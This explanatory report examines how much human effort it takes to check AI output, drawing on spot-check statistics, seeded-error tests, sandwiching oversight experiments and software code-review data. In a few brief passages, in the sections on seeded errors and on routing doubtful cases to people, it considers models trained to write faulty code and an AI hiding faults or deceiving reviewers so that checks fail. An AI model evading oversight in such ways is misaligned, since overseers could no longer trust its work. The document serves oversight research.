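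In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every logical step of a proof written as code, so a reviewer doesn't have to. The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a statement in kinetic theory that Lean accepted but that was only trivially true, because the class of functions it referred to contained only zero. A human reviewer caught the problem. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking only these saves a lot of time, but only on work that someone can state formally.

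When reviewers find no errors, we can conclude less from that if we don't know how often they miss them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. They found no surviving confirmed error of substance in a principal result, but the assessments varied in depth, and some only partly checked what the proofs depended on. Planting a few errors in similar proofs would show how often such reviewers catch them.

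### What a passed spot check is worth

Reviewers of long outputs often check only a sample. Suppose an output contains 50 claims, two of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 10 at random and recognises any error among them. The output passes if both errors are among the 40 unchecked claims, which has a (40 ÷ 50) × (39 ÷ 49), or 64%, chance of happening. The reviewer would have to check 34 claims to reduce that chance to 10%. At six minutes per claim, checking time would rise from one hour to 3.4 hours.

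Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the general formula. If a faulty output has n claims and f errors, and the reviewer checks b claims, then

q = chance that the faulty output passes = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. They then calculate the probability that an output is free of errors given that it has passed, which they call the predictive value of pass:

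predictive value of pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the probability, before any checks, that the output has no errors. If p is 50%, passing 10 checks in the example raises the probability to 61%, and passing 34 raises it to 91%. Someone who would lose nine times as much from a faulty output as they would gain from a sound one should require at least 90%, so 10 checks are too few for them but 34 are enough.

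Longer outputs need more checking even if they contain no more errors. With two errors and the same p, reaching a predictive value of 80% takes 5 checks in an output of 10 claims and 40 in an output of 80. If the reviewer always makes 5 checks, adding 70 correct claims to a faulty output of 10 raises its chance of passing from 22% to 88%. Predictive value therefore drops as outputs get longer, but it drops much less if the number of errors grows with the length.

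As a model improves, its faulty outputs become harder to catch, but more of its outputs are error-free. Suppose a newer model's faulty outputs contain one error instead of two. A reviewer now has to check 45 of the 50 claims to cut the chance that a faulty output passes to 10%. But if 90% of the newer model's outputs are error-free before checking, an output that passes just 10 checks is 92% likely to be error-free. The user can be more confident than with the older model, but the hour of checking has added only two percentage points.

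Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial outputs assembled from labelled claims. They sampled claims at random and used a checker that never made a mistake. Those conditions almost guarantee agreement with the formula, so the test provides little evidence about real reviews. A reviewer who knows which claims look suspicious should do better than random sampling, but real reviewers also overlook errors in the claims they check. A reviewer who recognised each error only 30% of the time, roughly the *BMJ* rate, could check all 50 claims and still pass the output 49% of the time.

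### How many seeded errors are enough

Sample size also limits what a seeded-error study can prove. If reviewers find all 60 errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because reviewers with that rate would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. To lower this upper 95% confidence bound to 1%, reviewers would have to find about 300 errors without missing any. With one error per output and two hours per review, that would take 600 hours, not counting the clean controls.

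Comparing two models takes more seeded errors. Researchers need about 435 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Small samples of apparently sound work also give imprecise estimates. The experts who upheld 26 of the AI judge's 29 flags also read 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as valid but different from the human version. Even if all 18 were correct, up to about 15% of the 371 could contain errors.

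The problem is worst for rare, serious errors, where seeding them is faster than waiting for natural ones. If one output in 1,000 contains a catastrophic fault, researchers would need about 300,000 outputs to observe 300 cases, but they can plant 300 straight away. They can then measure the miss rate for such faults, though they have to estimate separately how often the model makes them.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

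People who plant errors may choose ones that are too easy or too strange. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models quickly found them all, and he had to delete text from the papers to make the task harder. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a test of how well models review mathematics, warns that inserting errors can produce ones that would not arise in practice. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a detector on a model's internal activity. It did well at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on faulty programs from the team's own model, which nobody had told to mislead.

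The objection is especially serious for comparisons between model generations, because a model's faults change as it improves while a standard set of planted faults stays the same. Reviewers might keep finding 80% of the planted faults while the model's real faults become harder to see.

One remedy is to collect errors that models made and that were discovered later, plant those, and update the collection with each generation of models. The collection will still omit errors that nobody has discovered. Litvak suggests correcting the count of natural errors by assuming that, if reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, they have also found only 10% of the natural ones. He acknowledges that this fails for types of error that no reviewer catches.

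Reviewers might also look harder because they know they are being tested. One of Godlee's groups did not know, and the groups performed about equally well. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also found no apparent effect in another trial of peer review. But in a study by Schroter and colleagues, some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. These reviewers either assumed the papers must be good or realised that someone had corrupted them and searched more carefully.

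A bigger difficulty may be that faults are more common in tests than in ordinary work. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, people check less as the AI's failure rate falls. A reviewer who meets a fault in every second test paper may therefore be more alert than one who sees a fault once a month at work. Researchers could plant faults in ordinary work at a realistic rate and reveal them before anyone uses the output. At one planted fault per 50 outputs, a test with 60 planted faults would take 3,000 reviews, which is practical only where those reviews would have happened anyway.

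## The case for testing with overseers who know less than the model

Most tests of reviewers use people who are qualified to judge the work. GDPval's graders came from the same occupations as the people whose work they graded, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers knew how medical research is done. Reviewers of AI work may not have this advantage for long. If models come to know more than the people who check them, results from qualified reviewers will be a poor guide to how long checking takes and how many errors it misses.

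Researchers cannot study that situation directly, because nobody would know the right answers needed to score the reviewers. But someone with no legal training who asks a chatbot about contract law may already know less than the chatbot, while a lawyer can still tell whether that person ended up with the right answer. The main argument for sandwiching is that it lets researchers watch people check work they don't fully understand while experts can still grade the result.

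### Three roles and two loops

The idea comes from Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She suggested looking for ways to help people less capable than a model reproduce the judgements of people more capable than it. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to get equally good results from it. In another, people who barely know French supervise a model that translates between French and English.

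Cotra also wanted researchers to show, or at least argue, that the human work of oversight would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long to evaluate. If a task replaces ten times as many expert hours but takes barely longer to check, the cost-to-value ratio falls to about a tenth, assuming the same acceptance rate, whereas if checking time also grows tenfold, the ratio stays the same. Later experiments have mostly measured accuracy, not how the work of oversight grows.

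Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

- The non-expert participants understand the task but lack knowledge or skills they would need to do it reliably or to supervise a model doing it.
- The model has most of the necessary knowledge, but people cannot count on it to use that knowledge well.
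- The expert evaluators can judge the result, and take part only at the end.

In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts then compare the result with what they could have got from the model by supervising it themselves. In the outer loop, researchers revise the supervision method and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such methods fail.

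The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because in real use no experts would be there to report a failure. The design therefore tests both whether people find the faults and whether they know when they have checked enough.

### The share of the gap recovered

A natural way to score such an experiment is to ask how far the model's help brings novices towards expert performance:

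share of the gap recovered = (assisted novice − unaided novice) ÷ (expert − unaided novice)

In a hypothetical test, people judge whether a model's drafts are sound. Novices working alone judge 60% of drafts correctly, experts 90%, and novices with an AI assistant 78%. The assisted novices close 18 points of the 30-point gap between unassisted novices and experts, or 60% of it.

That result could come mostly from the assistant's own accuracy. If its verdicts are right 75% of the time, a novice who simply copied them would recover 50% of the gap, and the novices' own judgement added only three percentage points of accuracy. Researchers can isolate that contribution by replacing the unaided novice's score with the assistant's, which gives (78 − 75) ÷ (90 − 75), or 20%.

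The formula contains no measure of time, so a method that takes ten minutes per draft and one that takes ten hours can get the same score. Researchers can fix this by assigning time limits at random and calculating the share of the gap recovered at each limit. They should give the unaided novices the same limits, or the benefit of extra time will look like a benefit of the assistant. Suppose assisted novices recover 40% of the gap in half an hour per draft, 60% in an hour and a half, and 65% in three hours. A team that requires 60% needs 1.5 hours of checking per draft. If each accepted draft replaces 10 hours of expert work and reviewers accept half of the drafts, the cost-to-value ratio is 1.5 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.3. A team that requires 80% may not reach it with these novices, however long they work, and would need experts or a better assistant.

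Novice time is also cheaper. At $30 an hour for novices and $120 for experts, the novice's 1.5-hour review costs $45, while an expert who needs one hour costs $120. But the expert takes less time, so a study has to state whether it compares reviewers in dollars or hours.

The share is less suitable as a standard of confidence. If a newer model's faults are subtler and unaided novices' scores fall to 50%, recovering 60% of the gap brings them to only 74%, four points less than before, so the checking has got worse even though the share is unchanged. The share is also imprecise, because it combines three uncertain scores. With 200 independent verdicts in each condition of the example, the 60% has a margin of error of about 23 points. A study should therefore report the scores, and preferably the miss rate, alongside the share.

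### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with a chatbot that is now long obsolete. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could talk to the model however they liked. The experiment made them "novices" in two ways. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, and covered subjects the participants did not know. Others came from QuALITY, a test about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to read a story that would normally take 15 to 30.

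| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap recovered by people with the model | 55% | 63% |
| Gap recovered by the model alone | 26% | 41% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. People with the model did about ten points better than either could do alone, as one would hope. On QuALITY, people with a model's help recovered almost two thirds of the gap in a third or less of the time it would take to read the story.

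The evidence is thin, however. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. The expert score for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real use. They were overconfident too. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

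Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging reason for the MMLU result. Participants did worse on questions where they had talked to the model for more than one turn. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone having to spot an error, but the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person knew.

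The pattern may instead arise because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also does not appear in the QuALITY data. But the suggestion still matters for tracking the cost of checking across model generations. If people contribute mainly facts that the model lacks, their contribution will shrink as models learn more, even if they get no worse at checking.

### When checking does no better than trust

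Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on which people were unlikely to know anything the model did not. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They guessed at each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. People spent about seven minutes on each question.

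The participants' accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 75%. If we assume a perfect expert would score 100%, the participants closed 36% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the expert's. They would have closed 44% by always accepting the model's answer. A researcher who compared assisted people only with unaided people would have called this a success.

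Accuracy, though, treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. The overall accuracy implies that they also failed to endorse about 103 of the model's 576 right answers. Someone who always trusted the model would have got all 192 wrong and all 576 right. Leaving aside the time it took, checking was therefore worth it if a missed error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. In safety work, a missed error would usually do far more harm than that.

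These participants still missed 62.5% of the wrong answers and spent roughly 90 hours in total, or an hour and a quarter for each one they caught. For 20 of the 72 they caught, the model gave the right answer itself during the conversation. In most of the other cases, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

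Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy. It did help people when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants were freelancers who had done acceptable work on a smaller version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the internet for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

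Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Each participant earned $17.50 for twenty minutes of checking, which produced no more correct answers than accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Someone who reads a well-argued answer and then confirms two of its minor claims may come to trust its conclusion too.

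A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had seen one. The group was too small to prove much, but if people and models are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should be more accurate than using either alone, as long as the people form theirs before they see the model's.

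### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. More careful human raters had already supplied the correct verdicts. The AI system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of valid judgements that agreed to measure its confidence.

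The system was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. People did better only where the system's confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the system's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

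The saving in human time is larger than the gain in accuracy. People had to judge only 15% of the sentences, with five or six ratings for each. At the first wave's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, that is about 60 hours of work, compared with about 420 for the whole set. People corrected about 30 more verdicts than they changed from right to wrong, so each extra correct verdict took about two hours. Doubtful sentences probably take longer than average to rate, so the real time may be longer.

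This saving is risky because no person would have seen about 125 of the system's roughly 236 mistakes, which were on sentences where it was confident. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best combined accuracy on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also depends on the system's confidence being informative. It was informative here, but it might not be if an AI system were hiding a fault, since appearing certain would keep a person from checking its work.

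Jain and colleagues then looked for the best way to help people with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the system's reasoning and verdict helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations helped when it was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had this evidence.

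The evidence may not account for all of that last gain, because the assisted ratings came later than the unassisted ones, from a pool that included people who had practised. In a third wave, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority votes with the system's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

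People had also slowed down. The average pace fell from 25 ratings an hour in the first wave (2.4 minutes each) to 13 in the third (4.6 minutes each). The third-wave figure combines assisted and unassisted people, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from taking longer. If the extra time caused the improvement, better checking took nearly twice as long per rating.

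Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the system and to lose when the system was better. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is by definition better than the people overseeing it, so beating the model is a demanding test.

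### Helping people specify the work

Some oversight can happen before a model starts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who want a website but cannot write professional requirements for one. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". Each answer shapes the questions that follow, and a model then writes a requirements document. The system is scored by the share of the user's real requirements that the document satisfies.

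| Model writing the document | No interaction | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues' headline figure is a 54% improvement for Gemini over ordinary chat when using the tree. Gemini's gain is only 19% when the baseline is a coding tool that wrote the document without asking anything. Against that same baseline, the gains are 39% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude.

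Another language model simulated the users in this comparison, and a third did the grading. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how the same person would have done with ordinary chat, or how much time users spent. Clearer requirements could make the finished website easier to check, since a reviewer would have a list to check it against, but answering dozens of questions takes time, and that time belongs in the numerator of the ratio.

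### Comparing experts with novices

A simpler experiment leaves out the assistant. Researchers give the same outputs to people with different levels of expertise and record how long they take and how often they are right. This can show how a lack of knowledge affects speed and accuracy, but not whether a method of oversight works. If novices reach the same accuracy as experts in three times as long, extra time can make up for their lack of knowledge. If their accuracy levels off well below the experts', more time will not close the gap.

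The best-known data of this kind come from GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by Rein and colleagues. It has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

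On these questions, half an hour of research did little to replace specialist training. Recchia and colleagues' ten unassisted participants did better with 20 minutes per question, scoring 73% where guessing would give 50%. That is 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 12% for the non-experts in GPQA. The difference may lie in the questions, since a dictionary can settle whether a Lojban word means "cry" or "scream", but a problem in quantum mechanics may require a chain of reasoning that no web page contains. The extent to which extra time can make up for missing knowledge therefore seems to depend on the subject, and an average over many subjects would hide this.

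GPQA is also limited as evidence here because its participants had to answer the questions, whereas a reviewer starts with a proposed answer and an argument for it. The argument could make the task easier by pointing to the relevant facts, or harder by misleading the reviewer. None of the experiments described here timed experts and novices as they checked the same AI outputs. Such a study could use existing methods, with reviewers from several levels of expertise, random time limits and outputs with known faults.

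### How well novices represent future overseers

People who check advanced AI research will presumably be researchers. They will know less than the model about some things, but they will have experience judging arguments, know how models tend to fail, and have colleagues and software to help them. An online participant who knows nothing about contract law may lack all of this. A poor result with such participants could therefore underestimate how well researchers would do.

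Differences between people make this objection more serious. The two people Bowman and colleagues excluded scored 84% and 89% unaided, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Two of the ten unassisted people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers. An AI company would try to hire people like these, and an experiment that excludes them or averages their scores with everyone else's gives little evidence of how they would do.

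One reply is to recruit able people from outside the field, as Rein and colleagues did, so that reviewers differ from experts mainly in knowledge. But testing with novices may also make the results too optimistic, because the models in these experiments were not trying to deceive anyone and every question had a definite answer. The gap in knowledge between a future model and its reviewer may also be much larger than the gap between a lawyer and a layperson.

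Critics can also say that paid participants do not try very hard. Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour and offered no reward for correct answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, knowing about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect, but the bonus was an odd incentive because it depended on whether a model could improve by imitating the participant's strategy. Their second experiment provides better evidence against the criticism. Partway through, they began paying $15 for each correct answer and let people research for longer than 20 minutes. Few people took the extra time, and accuracy stayed at about the level of the model's answers. This suggests that lack of effort was not the only problem, although the two phases also had different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment.

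The hardest problem with sandwiching experiments is that they need experts who are better than the model, and eventually there will be none. Such experts exist in fewer subjects every year. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its model o1 had outscored PhD-level experts on a subset of GPQA.

Researchers can delay the point at which no expert knows enough to judge the model's work. Experts can work in teams, or spend days on a question that the overseer has to settle in an hour. Researchers can also plant errors in the work, so that they know where the faults are even when no expert could find them unaided. Another option is to limit what the overseer knows instead of finding a stronger expert, as Bowman and colleagues did when they gave people five minutes with a story. Anyone who has read the whole story can then act as the expert, however capable the model is at other tasks.

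None of this tests a model that knows more than everyone, so researchers have to extrapolate. The most useful data would come from varying the gap in knowledge between the overseer and the model. Researchers could give the same oversight method to specialists, scientists in neighbouring fields and laypeople, with both weaker and stronger models, and record the miss rate and the hours in each case. If the hours needed to reach a given miss rate rise slowly as the gap widens, there is some reason to expect the method to remain practical. If people stop catching errors when the gap is only as wide as that between a chemist and a physicist, there is little reason to expect the method to work on a model that knows more than both.

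## Whether checking gets cheaper in practice: evidence from software

Software is a good place to study how the effort of checking AI work changes over time, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do. A developer usually submits new code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people can inspect and discuss before merging it into the product. The records show who wrote each change, who commented on it and how long it waited.

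The dispute is about reviewing time per accepted change, which equals the average time per review divided by the acceptance rate. Better models should raise the acceptance rate. Optimists expect reviews to become quicker as well, or even unnecessary. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code by themselves, can replace human review. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70% of a vetted subset called SWE-bench Verified. Pessimists expect reviewing to use up any time saved, because AI systems produce changes faster than people can read them.

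Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reduce this disagreement to one parameter, φ. In their economic model of software production, an hour of review makes at most φ units of AI output usable, and output that nobody has reviewed is worth nothing:

usable AI output = min(AI output, φ × review hours)

Each usable unit therefore takes at least 1 ÷ φ hours to check. If φ stays the same, a model that writes ten times as much code adds no usable code once its reviewers have no time left. If φ grows with each generation of models, each unit takes less time to check, and in the limit nobody needs to review. Demirer and colleagues could not estimate φ from their data, so evidence on it has to come from studies of review.

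### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR published a study of how well SWE-bench scores reflect what maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, would accept. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes that attempted 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. This seems fair, since a side check of failed changes on 27 problems found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work.

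The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. A maintainer had once approved these changes, so many of the rejections were probably mistakes, although standards may have risen since. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. With only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include.

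On the adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, and maintainers accepted a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests. At those rates, reviewing a change that passed the tests saves time only if the review takes less than a third to a half as long as writing the change.

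Some rejected changes had style problems or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests, so reviewers still had to check whether the code worked. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose a lot, but so did the number of changes that passed the tests without working. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

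METR also estimated each model's 50% time horizon under both standards:

| Model | Test-passing changes reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizon estimates are rough because the problems differ little in length and METR had to extrapolate. But the tests overstate the newest model's horizon by a factor of six or seven, which is too much for noise to explain.

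### Whether acceptance is falling behind

The trend in the gap between test scores and acceptance matters more than its size for judging whether checking takes less effort over time, but the evidence on that trend is weak. Acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn.

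Even a clear widening of the gap between test scores and acceptance rates would not show that reviews were becoming less productive. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If the test score rises from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, but a review of a passing change is still as likely to end in acceptance.

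The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. These times and the maintainers' verdicts are enough to calculate the cost-to-value ratio for five models on the same problems, but METR's write-up gives no results for either time measure.

The low acceptance rates also have limits as evidence. The models had one attempt, while a human developer would revise the code after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The human versions of these changes averaged about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about large pieces of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and newer models may do better.

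### Repair time and total time

METR had compared tests with human review once before, in August 2025. That comparison used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 much larger tasks, for which the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of it ready to merge. They estimated that the passing code would need about 26 minutes more work on average, roughly a third of the time a person had taken to do the task.

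With no accepted changes, the accept-or-reject formula gives an infinite cost-to-value ratio. If repairs count as part of checking, the ratio for the code that passed is about a third, plus the time it takes to read the code and find the faults. A developer who could do both quickly would have saved time, even though the model never produced an acceptable change.

METR's trial from early 2025 measured the total time sixteen experienced developers took to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. As Dubach notes in a blog post on the trial, they thought AI had made them 20% faster, so researchers cannot rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

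Reviewing and cleaning up AI output accounted for only part of the slowdown. When developers could use AI, screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time on this work. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for the model.

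*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey of engineers that gives a similar impression. Of 67 answers about how people lost time when using agents, 18% mentioned verifying the output, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 49% mentioned output that was wrong or poor. The 18% probably understates the time spent checking, because when output is wrong but plausible, most of the wasted time goes into discovering the error.

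METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The change since the first trial could mean that checking has become faster. It could also mean that the newer tools wrote better code, which developers accepted more often but took just as long to check.

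How people divide the work with an agent also matters. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved. Sessions of "vibe coding", in which the agent writes the code, took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines saved, compared with 5.5 minutes when people and agents both wrote code and 7.6 minutes when people wrote it. These times exclude the periods before and after a session, when people may do much of their checking.

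### Longer waits for review

Company data cover far more developers than METR's trials but measure attention less directly. In 2026, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which tracks the work of engineering teams, to study 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, they found that developers with AI produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but the amount of completed software did not rise significantly. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

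Those are elapsed days, and a change presumably spends most of them waiting. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 8, at irregular times. In the simplest queueing model, a change spends an average of 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day, in review. If 9 arrive each day, it spends 1 ÷ (10 − 9), or a full day. The delay doubles, although each review takes the same work as before. In the same model, if reviewers were busy 59% of the time before AI, the 23% increase in pull requests would lengthen the delay by 49% on its own.

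The delay still matters, because with 23% more changes arriving and each one staying in review 49% longer, about 83% more changes are under review at any time. But we can't tell from this whether a reviewer needs more minutes per change.

Comments are better evidence of reviewers' attention. TechRadar reports that reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request and that the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. Because the number of pull requests also grew, the total number of comments rose by about 66%. Some of these comments may come from automated reviewers, in which case human effort grew by less.

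Accounts of the study differ on the quality of the code. TechRadar writes that AI-generated code needed substantially more corrections, while Jellyfish says that quality does not seem to be suffering. Both could be true if reviewers found the extra faults and had them corrected before merging. In that case, the longer reviews kept quality up, and shortening them might let more faults through.

In a related analysis, Chen and Stratton treat a firm as having adopted AI once it began using a business licence for the coding tools GitHub Copilot or Cursor. If the review figures use the same definition, they compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, and cannot show whether work from a newer model takes more or less time to check than work from an older one.

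### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

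Only part of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, and with coworkers in the same month, and estimate a gain of about 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
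|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds (21% of 3.1 is about 0.65, compared with 0.39 at the start), but the number that received none roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

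Data from He and colleagues suggest that the company saved reviewing time largely by checking less. Before volume increased, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

He and colleagues also compared changes that the company had labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge and drew 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Both kinds of change faced the same backlog, so the volume of work is less likely to explain the difference here than in Chen and Stratton's data. But developers may use AI for different kinds of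 task, and the extra 20% is again elapsed time.

### Faster merges in open source

Some studies of open-source projects suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than those from people. This may be because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks. But pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones, which suggests that people did not find them easier to check.

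A fast merge can also mean that nobody looked closely. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex cut the time to close a pull request by a factor of ten, but questioned how deep the reviews were. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core project members.

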